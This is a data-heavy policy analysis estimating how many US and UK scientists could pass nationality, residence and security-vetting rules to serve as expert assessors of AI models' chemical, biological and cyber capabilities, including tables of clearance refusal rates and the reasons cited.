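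The table is a snapshot of people at different career stages and does not follow one class over time. Some of those who never became citizens left the United States and dropped out of the count. Of 44,450 temporary visa holders who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 were still in the country in 2023, so more than a quarter had left within about six years, according to NCSES figures quoted by AAU, an association of research universities. Older classes also started with a different mix of students, since the number of science and engineering doctorates going to temporary visa holders rose by 76% over the past two decades, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026).

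Among employed doctorate holders born in Asia, 42% were not US citizens, compared with 27% of those born in Europe. People born in Asia made up about three-quarters of all non-citizens in the survey.

Because of this age pattern, the citizenship rule mainly excludes postdoctoral researchers and people in their first permanent jobs from AI assessments. A postdoc at the bench may be the best judge of whether an AI model's advice on a cell culture problem would work with the equipment and kits that laboratories use today. For such questions, the field-wide figures probably understate the loss. NCSES's tables do not combine field, citizenship and years since the doctorate, so the loss among young microbiologists is unknown. The rule excludes hardly anybody who worked on biological defense in the 1990s.

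The pattern also means that changes in student numbers take a long time to affect the number of scientists who are citizens. The number of people starting full-time doctoral programs in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in 2025, although total doctoral enrollment was stable, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). Students who started that year would mostly graduate in the early 2030s. If the immigrants among them naturalize at the pace in the table, much of the resulting shortfall in citizens would not appear until the 2040s.

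### People the survey leaves out

The largest gap in the SDR is that it leaves out everyone who earned their doctorate abroad. For example, it excludes a virologist with a PhD from Heidelberg who has run a laboratory in Maryland for twenty years and been a US citizen for ten.

Unlike the SDR, the National Survey of College Graduates, a wider federal survey, includes people with foreign degrees. It put the foreign-born share of doctoral scientists and engineers at 43% in 2021. In the SDR, 39% of employed doctorate holders were foreign-born in 2023. The difference gives a rough idea of how many people the SDR misses. If everyone with a foreign doctorate were foreign-born and the two surveys otherwise matched, people with foreign doctorates would make up about 7% of the total, because 93 US-trained people, 39% of them foreign-born, plus 7 foreign-trained immigrants make a group that is 43% foreign-born.

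Adding foreign-trained scientists would lower the citizen share, but not by much. If none of them were citizens, the share across all fields would fall from 85% to 79%, but that assumption is too pessimistic. *STEM Talent* (2026), a workforce report from the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, found that 52% of foreign-born workers in these fields were naturalized citizens in 2023 and another 5% were citizens by birth. If the foreign-trained group is similar, the overall share would be about 83%, and the number of citizens would rise by roughly 5%. These estimates are rough because the two surveys cover different years and may define "scientists and engineers" differently. The correction is probably larger in university biology, where many postdocs earned their doctorates abroad.

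That 5% is also why published foreign-born figures sometimes differ. The National Science Board counts anyone born outside the US and its territories as foreign-born, including people born abroad to an American parent. The Census Bureau does not count this last group as foreign-born. The SDR's "native born" column includes about 9,300 such people, who have been citizens from birth and so are not excluded by citizenship rules.

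The workforce report covers people at every level of education, from electricians to physicists, so its averages are only a loose guide to doctoral scientists. But they show how much naturalization varies by country of origin. Of workers from India, 59% were not citizens, compared with 12% of those from Vietnam.

The SDR also leaves out physicians who don't have a research doctorate. NCSES draws the survey's sample from its yearly count of new research doctorates, which excludes professional degrees such as the MD, according to a note in NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas Were from China or India*. An infectious disease doctor with only an MD would therefore be missing, even if she had treated viral hemorrhagic fevers and would be useful to ask about a model's answers on symptoms or transmission.

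The 2023 round also covers only doctorates earned before July 2021. It therefore omits several newer classes, which contain more non-citizens than older ones. Including them would raise the headcount and lower the citizen share slightly.

The tables above count only employed scientists, but the survey also covers retired ones. Among people under 76, the SDR found 2,550 retired microbiologists, compared with 15,600 employed ones, as well as 10,950 retired chemists and 2,400 retired computer scientists. Nearly all of these retirees are probably citizens, since 98% of employed doctorate holders aged 65 to 75 are. They would add about a sixth to the pool in microbiology and chemistry.

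About 85,200 doctorate holders living in the US had worked after retiring, and 39% of them said one reason was that someone had asked them to stay or return. This group might be a good place to look for chemists who remember how the US destroyed its chemical weapons, although retired people may have been away from the laboratory for years.

### Virologists

The SDR has no virology row, so the closest figures come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of new research doctorates from American universities. It measures how many people enter a field rather than how many work in it.

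American universities awarded 91 doctorates in virology in 2024, 23 to temporary visa holders and 68 to citizens and permanent residents, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status, ethnicity*. In the edition for 2023, NCSES counted 111, with 20 going to temporary visa holders, 88 to citizens and permanent residents, and 3 to people of unknown status. The rise in the visa holders' share from 18% to 25% may be chance, since the numbers are so small. Over the two years combined, their share was 21%.

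The census counts citizens and permanent residents together, so somewhat fewer than 68 new virologists a year could apply for a clearance on graduation.

The SDR counts 25,400 employed doctorate holders in microbiology and immunology combined. Virology accounted for 8% of new doctorates in those fields in 2024 and 10% in 2023. Applying those shares to the whole group gives roughly 2,100 to 2,600 virologists, of whom about 1,900 to 2,400 would be citizens if the group's 91% citizen share holds for them. This estimate assumes that virologists have made up the same share of graduates for decades and stay in work at the same rate as other microbiologists. It also leaves out the certainly many people who study viruses after a doctorate in biochemistry or molecular biology.

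In the other fields, new graduates are much less likely than working scientists to be citizens. Temporary visa holders earned 37% of chemistry doctorates in 2024, 32% of those in nuclear engineering and 58% of those in computer science. In the SDR, temporary residents made up 5%, 3% and 9% of employed doctorate holders in those fields. Using the graduation figures for the whole profession would make it look far more foreign than it is.

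### Why computer science is a poor stand-in for computer security

The computer science row is the weakest of the four as a count of relevant experts, because most of its 31,050 people work on something other than breaking into computers, such as databases, graphics or the theory of algorithms. Many would need months of training before they could judge whether an AI model had found a serious security flaw or only described one convincingly.

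The row also leaves out the large part of the security profession that has no doctorate. People enter the field from software jobs, the military, bachelor's degrees or their own experiments, and an employer is more likely to care about the flaws they have found than about a dissertation. Neither the SDR nor the census of new doctorates has a row for security. The only official count that does is NCSES's *Doctorate holding nonfaculty researcher counts, by detailed field*, which covers university researchers who are not faculty members. For 2023 it lists 16 in computer and information systems security, compared with 194 in computer science. It leaves out professors, companies and government agencies, where most of the experts work, so it is almost no help in estimating the size of the profession.

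The citizen share is probably off too. Computer science doctorates attract unusually many foreign students, and the wider technical workforce is less foreign. Based on National Science Board figures, about 27% of workers at all education levels in science and engineering occupations, which include software developers and computer support specialists, were foreign-born in 2023. If 42% of those foreign-born workers were non-citizens, as in the science and technology workforce overall, a citizens-only rule would exclude about 11% of workers in these occupations. The share is likely higher, because 28% of the foreign-born workers are Indian immigrants, who are less likely to have naturalized. If half of the foreign-born workers were non-citizens, the rule would exclude 14%.

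These shares are for scientists and engineers in general and may not fit security specialists, but they suggest that a citizenship rule would exclude less than half the 33% share of cyber assessors that the computer science row implies. The number of people who could do this work can't be worked out from the shares alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of information security analysts to grow by 29% between 2024 and 2034, one of the fastest rates of any science or engineering occupation, but many analysts monitor networks and respond to alerts, and only some of them could write or judge an attack.

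## How many UK scientists meet the nationality, residence and vetting rules?

About 36% of bioscience academics at UK universities are not UK nationals, compared with 38% in chemistry and 48% in computing. They cannot take reserved posts, but they can apply to join the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) chemical and biological team if they have lived in the UK long enough. AISI is inconsistent about how long that is. The share of applicants who then fail vetting is secret.

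### Nationality by field

The figures below describe staff on December 1, 2022, and come from *Equality in higher education* (2024), a report by Advance HE, a body that supports universities. The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA), which collects staff details from British universities, has data two years newer. Its latest results, *Higher education staff statistics UK* (2026), were published on February 19 and cover the 2024/25 academic year. The index to HESA's tables, *Higher Education Staff Data*, lists one that divides academics by department and nationality group.

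| Department | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals | Non-UK share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosciences | 8,530 | 4,785 | 36% |
| Clinical medicine | 15,900 | 7,300 | 31% |
| Veterinary science | 1,015 | 375 | 27% |
| Pharmacy and pharmacology | 1,570 | 600 | 28% |
| Chemistry | 2,340 | 1,430 | 38% |
| Chemical engineering | 535 | 670 | 56% |
| IT, systems sciences and software engineering | 4,495 | 4,085 | 48% |
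| Electrical, electronic and computer engineering | 2,025 | 2,085 | 51% |
| Physics | 2,815 | 2,175 | 44% |

These counts come from Advance HE's ethnicity tables, which leave out anyone whose ethnicity is unknown, so the headcounts are too low. Universities UK, the universities' association, counted 77,725 non-UK academics that year, or 32.7% of the total, compared with 68,450, or 31.9%, in the Advance HE tables. If the missing people are spread evenly across fields, the true headcounts are about a tenth higher and the non-UK shares about a percentage point higher.

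The non-UK share has probably risen since 2022. It was 25% across all subjects in 2012/13, and the share of academics from outside the European Union grew from 17% to 18% in the year to December 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Number of non-European Union academics in UK rises again* (2025). The total number of academics has changed little. It fell to 244,755 in 2024/25, which Kernohan, a journalist at the higher education site Wonkhe, notes was the first drop in more than a decade, though the sciences held up comparatively well.

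The British shares are far higher than those in the US, where non-citizens make up 7% of microbiologists, 14% of chemists and 33% of computer scientists. But the American survey covers doctorate holders in all jobs, while the British figures cover only universities, which employ many junior researchers on short contracts. Junior researchers are the most likely to come from abroad. In Advance HE's tables, non-UK nationals hold 48% of research-only posts, 24% of teaching-only posts and 26% of professorships. A rule limited to UK nationals would therefore mostly exclude bench researchers, much as the American citizenship rule does.

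The gap between chemistry and chemical engineering is also wider in Britain than in the United States, and more than half of Britain's academic chemical engineers could not take a reserved post.

### What the university figures measure

These statistics record current legal nationality, according to HESA's *Definitions*, so a foreign-born scientist who has naturalized counts as a UK national. That suits reserved posts, but it doesn't identify the people who may face extra questions where birthplace or past nationality matters, as in the Alan Turing Institute's hacking research job. The American survey separates naturalized from native-born citizens, but HESA does not, so the number of naturalized British scientists is unknown.

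HESA's definitions do not explain how universities should record dual nationals, such as a chemist with British and Italian passports, and refer readers to a coding manual for more on nationality. Advance HE puts each person in one column or the other. AISI accepts dual nationals for reserved posts, so if some universities record such a chemist as Italian, the table understates the number of people who qualify.

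The tables cover academics, only 56% of whom held a doctorate in 2022/23, according to HESA's *Higher Education Staff Data 2022/23*. The share is probably higher in the sciences, but the release does not give it by subject. The British headcount is broader than the American one because it includes people such as research assistants with master's degrees.

HESA also counts staff by "cost center", an accounting unit that roughly matches a university department. None is specific to virology or computer security. A virologist could appear under biosciences, clinical medicine, veterinary science or pharmacy, where the non-UK share ranges from 27% to 36%. Someone who splits their time between two departments counts as a fraction of a person in each, so the figures are not exact headcounts.

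The largest group missing from HESA's data is scientists who work outside universities, including those in drug companies, security firms and government laboratories such as Porton Down, where the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory works on chemical and biological defense. The data also exclude the Pirbright Institute, which studies viruses of farm animals. These employers probably have a higher share of staff who already hold a clearance than universities do, especially in defense. The UK does not appear to have a counterpart to the American survey of doctorate holders, so any figure for the size of this group is a guess. Self-employed consultants and people on short casual contracts are missing too.

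### The residence test

AISI has published at least three accounts of how long applicants must have lived in the UK to get Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV) clearance.

| Where AISI states the rule | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|
| General notice for the chemical and biological team, AI Security Institute | Not mentioned | At least 5 of the past 10 years, including 12 months in a row |
| Software engineer on that team, AI Security Institute | Normally the past 5 years | Typically around 10 years |
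| AI Security Institute's *Careers* page | Usually 2 or more recent years | Usually 10 or more years |

The first DV rule is much looser than the other two. A virologist who spent 2016 to 2021 in Singapore and has lived in Glasgow since then would meet it but fall well short of ten continuous years. The requirement for 12 consecutive months also excludes a few people with enough time in total, such as a researcher who has spent half of every year in Cambridge and half in Boston.

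Both job notices refer applicants to the same government page on clearance levels, so the differences may come from changes to that page between notices or from loose drafting. Words such as "normally" and "usually" suggest that most of these periods allow some exceptions. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) carries out the checks, but the department that needs the person usually decides whether to grant the clearance, according to *Decision notice* (2025), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law.

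The ruling also lists the official grounds for refusal:

- links with people or groups that threaten national security
- circumstances that could expose someone to pressure
- dishonesty
- other signs of unreliability

Short residence is not on the list, but a minimum period of residence seems to be a condition for applying, probably because the checks depend on records. Officials can look up a British criminal record and credit history directly, but for years spent abroad they may have to ask a foreign government, and some governments would give little help.

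A newly naturalized scientist can meet the nationality rule but still not meet the residence rule. British law normally requires at least five years' residence before naturalization, or three for someone married to a British citizen. Suppose Inés, the Chilean chemist from the earlier example, had moved to Leeds instead of Texas and become British after seven years. She could apply for a reserved post immediately, and she would meet every version of the SC rule. She would have met the looser DV rule after five years, before she was British, but under the ten-year version she would have to wait three more years. AISI's pages don't limit what kind of residence counts, so her years as a doctoral student would probably count.

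Vetting officers might then ask about her family in Chile. Neither foreign birth nor a recent change of nationality is among the official grounds for refusal. But the Vetting Decision Framework, which officers use to weigh risks, is secret, so applicants cannot find out how much their family ties will count against them, whereas American applicants can read the guidelines that adjudicators apply.

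### How many academics the residence test leaves

HESA lists no staff table on how long people have lived in the UK, so the share who meet the residence rule has to be assumed. Other figures give limited evidence about non-UK staff. The number of Chinese academics in the UK grew by 147.5% in the ten years to 2022/23, according to Universities UK. Even if none left in that time, at most about two-fifths of them could have held a UK academic job ten years earlier, although others may have been in the country as students. About 21% of non-UK academics left their university between 2021/22 and 2022/23, compared with about 15% of UK nationals, based on Advance HE's figures. Most of the leavers whose destination was known went to another job in the UK.

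The table below shows how much the choice of rule could matter. It assumes that 95% of UK nationals have lived in the country for five of the past ten years and 80% for all ten. For non-UK nationals, it assumes 60% and 25%. The ten-year figure for UK nationals is well below 100% because British scientists often do postdoctoral research abroad.

| Field | All academics, 2022 | Five of past ten years | Past ten years | Past ten years, UK nationals only |
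|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosciences | 13,315 | 11,000 | 8,000 | 6,800 |
| Chemistry | 3,770 | 3,100 | 2,200 | 1,900 |
| Computing | 8,580 | 6,700 | 4,600 | 3,600 |

On these assumptions, moving from the looser DV rule to the ten-year one removes about 3,000 bioscientists, and reserving the post for UK nationals removes another 1,200. Which rule removes more people depends heavily on the last assumption, the share of non-UK bioscientists who have lived in Britain for ten years. If that share were half, the stricter residence rule would remove about 1,800 people and the nationality rule about 2,400.

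Either way, thousands of academics in biosciences and computing could still apply. These totals cover whole departments, not only specialists, and don't account for vetting.

### Vetting outcomes are secret

In June 2024 someone asked the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for vetting policy, how many people had applied for SC and DV clearance in 2023, how many were refused and for what reasons. The Cabinet Office withheld the information on national security grounds, and the Information Commissioner upheld that decision on March 17, 2025.

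The requester argued that the totals would reveal nothing about how vetting works. People with these clearances include diplomats, builders and cleaners, so a national total would reveal little about any one agency. He also offered to limit the request to SC, which would exclude the people with the most sensitive access.

The Cabinet Office replied that the figures could still help a hostile state. A breakdown of reasons for refusal would show a spy which facts to leave out of an application. The number of clearances granted would indicate how many people there were to target, and refusals over several years could show how the government's tolerance of risk was changing. Officials also worried that someone could combine the figures with other public information, and they thought the same dangers applied to SC.

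The argument for secrecy is strongest for the reasons people are refused clearance. It is weaker for a single overall refusal rate, which would not reveal how many people hold a clearance or what applicants should hide. The Commissioner accepted that the figures looked harmless on their own, but thought malicious people might combine them with other data. He judged that a small chance of helping them outweighed the public's interest in knowing whether refusals were fair.

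The case also showed that the government's own records are incomplete. UKSV works for more than 140 customers, and some departments never tell it whether they granted the clearance. The Cabinet Office first said that it held all the figures, then admitted that it lacked the outcome for some DV cases. The Commissioner knows how many cases are missing an outcome but could not publish the number. Even a full release might therefore have given only an approximate refusal rate for DV.

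Ministers have taken the same position since. On April 20, 2026, an MP asked how many DV applicants in 2025 had received a clearance, how many had received one "with risk management", and how many had been unsuccessful or had their clearance withdrawn. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, gave no numbers in his answer eight days later, writing that the details would give insight into the size of the sensitive workforce and "the thresholds of our security safeguards" (Jarvis 2026, *Cabinet Office*). Clearances with risk management could matter for AI testing, since a clearance with conditions attached might not cover every kind of material, but there is no public count of them.

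In 2018 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, published the number of clearances processed between January 2017 and July 2018. These figures do not help much because they do not separate approvals from refusals.

The one small exception comes from the nuclear industry, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides DV cases for civil nuclear sites. Between April 2013 and April 2024, ONR told 25 people that it intended to deny them DV, according to its response to a freedom of information request, *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024). Eight of those notices came in the final year, compared with an average of fewer than two a year before that. ONR may have become stricter or received more applications, and with numbers this small, part of the rise could be chance. ONR is also less confident in its data from before April 2014.

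ONR did not give the number of applications, so its refusal rate cannot be calculated. The 25 notices would be 5% of cases if it handled 500 over those 11 years, or 0.5% if it handled 5,000. A notice of intention may also not end in a refusal, because the regulator could change its mind.

### Britain and the United States compared

The UK and US governments publish different parts of the funnel.

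| Information | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists by field and citizenship | Doctorate holders in all kinds of jobs, if their doctorate is American | University academics only |
| Naturalized citizens as a separate group | Published | Not separated in the staff statistics |
| Criteria for granting a clearance | Published guidelines | Broad grounds published, detailed framework secret |
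| Share of applicants refused | Published by some agencies | Withheld |

Without British refusal rates, the UK estimate can use American rates only as a rough substitute, and these could be too high or too low. Refusals could be more common in Britain because AISI's chemical and biological team accepts applicants of any nationality, while American applicants are all US citizens. They could also be less common, because the UK residence rule turns away people who have not lived in Britain long enough before vetting starts.

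## How many US citizens are refused a clearance, and do foreign ties matter?

US agencies seem to refuse or withdraw a clearance in 1% to 2% of cases, although a few intelligence agencies refuse far more. The CIA reported a denial rate of 8.5% for the fiscal year ending September 2015. No published rate covers scientists as a group, and auditors have found that much of the government's clearance data is wrong or missing. Foreign ties explain few of the known refusals, but they were the most common reason that cases at the intelligence agencies took more than a year.

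### From sponsorship to appeal

After an agency or contractor sponsors an applicant, the applicant fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, debts, drug use, arrests, foreign travel, and relatives and friends who are citizens of other countries. Investigators then check the answers against official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. DCSA conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. About two dozen other agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, conduct the rest.

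An adjudicator, not the investigators, decides the case by comparing the file with thirteen guidelines in *SEAD 4*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances across the government. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct (mostly honesty), finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the misuse of computers. The Department of Energy uses the same guidelines for access to nuclear secrets and to the material used in bombs.

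A problem under one guideline does not automatically lead to a refusal. The adjudicator makes a "whole-person" judgment that weighs nine factors, according to Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a 2026 guide on a recruitment site for people with clearances. The factors are:

- how serious the conduct was
- the circumstances
- how often and how recently it happened
- the person's age and maturity at the time
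- whether they acted voluntarily
- their motive
- whether they have reformed
- whether someone could use the matter to coerce them
- how likely it is to happen again

A chemist who ran up debts during a divorce and has been repaying them for three years would probably pass, but might not if they left the debts off the form.

An adjudicator who still has doubts after weighing everything must decide in favor of national security. This rule is harder on people with foreign ties than on most others, because someone with a brother in Tehran may have done nothing wrong and can't remove the concern the way a debtor can by paying off a loan.

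DCSA can also grant a clearance with conditions when it thinks it can manage the risk. Jones notes that this option covers finances, alcohol, drugs, crime and sexual behavior, but not foreign ties. Conditional clearances are also rare, with 100 issued between February and November 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Report* (2024), the minutes of a committee where officials and contractors discuss security rules.

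When an adjudicator plans to refuse a clearance to a defense contractor's employee, lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) first review the Statement of Reasons. The employee then receives the statement and has 20 days to answer it. In March 2026, DOHA's director said the lawyers had reviewed 1,024 statements over about a year and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

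The applicant can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. In 2021 DOHA reviewed 462 appeals against initial denials, upholding the denial in 335 and granting a clearance in 127, according to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022). More than a quarter of those who appealed got their clearance, though people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

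The rules on who may hold these hearings have changed twice since 2025. That year the Defense Department let people argue their case to DCSA by video before it decided (ClearanceJobs, *DoD Clarifies Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures for Certain Groups*, 2025). In May 2026 the Justice Department concluded in a legal opinion that an agency that investigates applicants cannot also hold the hearings that follow a refusal. The Pentagon then suspended DCSA's program, declared its past hearing decisions void and sent the cases to DOHA (ClearanceJobs, *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program*, 2026). An expert who lost before DCSA may now get another review if DCSA denied them a fair process, while one who won could face a new hearing if DOHA finds that an error probably harmed national security.

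### How many people hold a clearance

On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible to see classified information, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning an agency had briefed them and they could see classified information. The other 1.3 million had passed vetting but had no current access. Many of them support the military and may need access at short notice. About 1.38 million people were eligible for Top Secret, and 132,000 of them were not in access.

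GAO gives a higher, more recent figure of about 5.4 million for October 2022, but it includes people in sensitive jobs that involve no classified information. Around 5 million of the 5.4 million worked for the Defense Department or its contractors.

Neither count is broken down by occupation, so the number of cleared virologists or chemists is unknown. The records also contain errors. In fiscal 2015 the Pentagon suspended access for people whose personnel files listed them as non-citizens or left their citizenship blank, then restored it where the files turned out to be wrong. Several thousand people did not get their eligibility back, because they no longer needed it, according to ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*.

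### Refusals at the intelligence agencies

The same report is the last in which ODNI named the agencies behind the refusal rates. Denials apply to new applicants, and revocations apply to people an agency has vetted again.

| Agency | Denials, fiscal 2015 | Revocations, fiscal 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| NSA | 6.1% | 2.3% |
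| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 0.0% | 0.5% |

ODNI attributes the differences in agencies' denial rates to procedure. Differences in applicants' trustworthiness are unlikely to explain why the CIA's rate is 85 times the FBI's. The FBI and the State Department may first review whether someone is suitable for the job. If that review finds an automatic disqualifier, the personnel office cancels the application before it reaches an adjudicator, so it does not count as a denial. Other agencies consider everything at adjudication, so their denial figures would include the same person.

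ODNI also left out the number of cases behind each percentage, and some of those numbers may be tiny. In fiscal 2016 one agency had only two new Top Secret cases to report because most of its staff arrived with clearances from elsewhere, and both cases were unfinished, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2016 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*.

From that year ODNI replaced the agencies' names with numbers. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* lists denial rates from 0.0% to 6.6% in fiscal 2016 and from 0.0% to 5.9% in fiscal 2017. In both years, four of the ten agencies refused at least 2.5% of new applicants and the other six refused at most 0.3%. This gap is consistent with ODNI's explanation that some agencies remove unsuitable people before adjudication.

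After that the published series ends. ODNI dropped the section from its fiscal 2018 report, Jones found, and the fiscal 2019 report has the headings and charts for denials with every value blanked out. Since December 2019 the law has required ODNI to give Congress the numbers of favorable and unfavorable decisions. It does not require ODNI to publish them, and ODNI has released no edition since the fiscal 2019 report.

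### Refusals at the Defense Department

Most cleared people come under the Defense Department, and four sources give different refusal rates for it.

| Period | Cases | Refused or revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2016–19 | All Defense clearances | 5,657 a year on average, or roughly 0.8% |
| Fiscal 2021 | All cases at the Defense adjudication office | 1,810 of 836,461, or 0.22% |
| Slides dated October 2021 | Contractors' employees | 2,529 of about 180,800, or 1.4% |
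| Statement in March 2026 | Clearance applications and reinvestigations | About 2% |

Jones's 0.22% figure, calculated from the adjudication office's annual report, is almost certainly too low as a refusal rate for clearances. The office also judged people for "public trust" posts, which involve sensitive duties but not necessarily secrets, according to DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021). Its fiscal 2021 total included these cases, decisions about identity cards and follow-ups on security alerts, so the denominator is much larger than the number of people seeking a clearance.

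Fiscal 2021 was also an unusual year. Sean Bigley, a lawyer who represented clearance applicants, obtained the department's counts through a records request and published them in ClearanceJobs (2021). Denials and revocations fell from an average of 5,657 a year before the pandemic to 3,793 in fiscal 2020, and the fiscal 2021 count had reached only 1,421 by late April. Bigley thought the pandemic had slowed vetting, since it had not reduced applicants' debts or foreign ties.

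His figures did not include the number of cases, so the 0.8% in the table is his average divided by the 706,000 clearances a year, including renewals, that ODNI says the whole government approved over the same four years. That total is slightly too high for the Defense Department alone, but the department accounts for more than 90% of cleared people, so the error should be modest.

The contractor figure comes from DCSA (2021), slides for the same industry committee that break down 2,529 denials and revocations by type of case. That is more than the 1,810 reported for the entire department in fiscal 2021, although contractors are only one part of it. The slides may cover a different period or include decisions that were not yet final.

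The same slides show that far more cases ended without a decision than with a refusal. Of the 180,800 cases, 149,300 (83%) ended favorably. Most of the rest fell under headings such as "no action" and "loss of jurisdiction". According to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, DCSA loses jurisdiction when an applicant leaves the sponsoring employer while the case is open. Many of these people probably changed jobs. Others may have left because they expected a refusal, or because the employer got tired of waiting, and no refusal rate includes them.

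The 2% figure is inferred from a statement by DOHA's director, who told the committee that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably but gave no counts. Someone at the same meeting asked whether DCSA would start reporting how often it rejects applicants, and DCSA had not answered when the minutes were published in June.

### The audit of clearance data

Agencies that vet people send ODNI figures every quarter. GAO checked 305 of these figures, from seven agencies for spring 2024, against the agencies' own case records. It found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, together 63% of the sample. About half of the inaccurate figures were off by 50% or more.

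The errors affect the numbers needed to calculate a refusal rate. Agencies must report how many cases they complete, whether they end in approval, denial or revocation, and GAO found those counts inaccurate or incomplete at six of the seven agencies, according to Jones. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, reported 839 completed Top Secret cases for contractors in the quarter, while its case records contained 142. A hypothetical ten refusals that quarter would give a refusal rate of 1.2% using the reported number and 7% using the case records.

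GAO did not choose the seven agencies at random, so the 63% can't be generalized to all federal clearance data, though the seven report on more than 90% of cleared people. GAO could not check whether the case records were right, so a figure that passed the audit may still be wrong. In July 2026 GAO told ODNI that ODNI had still not dealt with the problem.

The audit covers data from 2024. Most of the published refusal rates are older and may be better or worse than the audited data. ODNI warned in its reports that some databases could not separate new clearances from renewals, so no one can work out a rate for new applicants from the published approvals.

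### Why none of these rates fits scientists

Employers screen people before sponsoring them, so the published refusal rates are probably lower than the rate would be across a whole profession. A company that needs a cleared chemist, for example, has little reason to sponsor someone with unpaid taxes and a recent drug conviction.

Scientists also differ from the people in the figures. The cleared population includes many young soldiers, guards and technicians, and financial problems are the most common reason for refusing contractors. Doctoral scientists are older and better paid, so they may have fewer debts, but they are more likely to have lived abroad or to have relatives or colleagues there. Their refusal rate could be higher or lower than average, and the reasons for refusal would probably differ.

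The closest available figures for weapons scientists come from the Energy Department. Its hearings office handles about 140 contested clearance cases a year from the national laboratories, according to Jones, and alcohol is the most frequent concern. In 2025 the department reported about 12,300 clearance decisions for its contractors, who run those laboratories. If the two figures are comparable, roughly one case in ninety leads to a formal dispute. This indicates only the order of magnitude of the refusal rate for weapons scientists, because some people win their hearings, others give up without a hearing, and the laboratories also employ many people who are not scientists.

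For the funnel estimate, a refusal rate between 1% and 8.5% is a reasonable assumption. That would exclude about 600 to 5,100 of the 59,550 chemists with American doctorates who are employed citizens. Even the higher number is well below the 9,600 chemists whom the citizenship rule excludes.

### The two guidelines on foreign ties

Naturalized citizens make up between a fifth and half of the US citizens with doctorates who work as scientists in the relevant fields. They face the same thirteen guidelines as everyone else, but two of those guidelines are more likely to affect immigrants.

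Guideline B, the foreign influence guideline, covers ties that could divide a person's loyalties or let someone abroad pressure them. These can be ties to relatives, friends, professional associates, property or business interests. Henderson (2019) notes that the guideline affects many naturalized citizens and children of immigrants, as well as people who marry or live with a foreign national. A US-born virologist with a long-standing collaborator at a Russian state laboratory could also have to explain the relationship.

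The adjudicator considers which country is involved, particularly whether its government is known to seek American secrets or whether the country has links with terrorism. A relative's job matters too. Inés, the Chilean chemist from earlier sections, has a mother in Santiago, who would probably cause little difficulty if she is a retired teacher. An Iranian-born chemist whose uncle works for the defense ministry in Tehran would have a much harder case.

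It can help an applicant if their contact with people abroad is rare and casual, or if their foreign property is worth little compared with what they own in the United States. The adjudicator can also decide that an applicant's ties to America are so deep and long-standing that they would side with the United States in any conflict. A scientist who has lived in Ohio for 25 years and raised children there has a better argument than one who recently naturalized.

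Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers conduct that suggests an applicant puts another country ahead of the United States, such as taking a job with a foreign government. It became easier for immigrants to satisfy in June 2017, when the current directive took effect. Under the previous version, using a right of foreign citizenship could disqualify an applicant, and holding a current foreign passport counted as using one. ClearanceJobs (2017) called the change the only major one in the new guidelines. Dual citizenship by itself is now an obstacle only if it conflicts with American interests or the applicant hides it. Inés would have to declare her Chilean passport and use her American one to enter and leave the United States.

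### What happens to applicants with foreign ties

No agency seems to publish refusal rates by birthplace or for people with relatives abroad. The best evidence is two counts that cover different people and years.

In October 2017, the Defense Security Service, which later became part of DCSA, wrote to Congress to explain why contractors' employees had been denied clearances that year. The letter, which Jones summarizes, covers 486 denials of people who had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016. Many of the denials cited more than one guideline.

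ODNI's fiscal 2015 report gives the causes of delay in intelligence agency cases that took longer than a year. The figures for the FBI, the NSA, the State Department, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office add up to 314 cases in which a single concern under the guidelines caused the delay.

| Concern | Contractor denials citing it, 2017 (486 cases) | Delays of more than a year, fiscal 2015 (314 cases) |
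|---|---|---|
| Finances | 378 | 58 |
| Personal conduct | 102 | 37 |
| Drugs | 66 | 17 |
| Crime | 63 | 25 |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 146 |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 2 |
| Alcohol | 21 | 22 |

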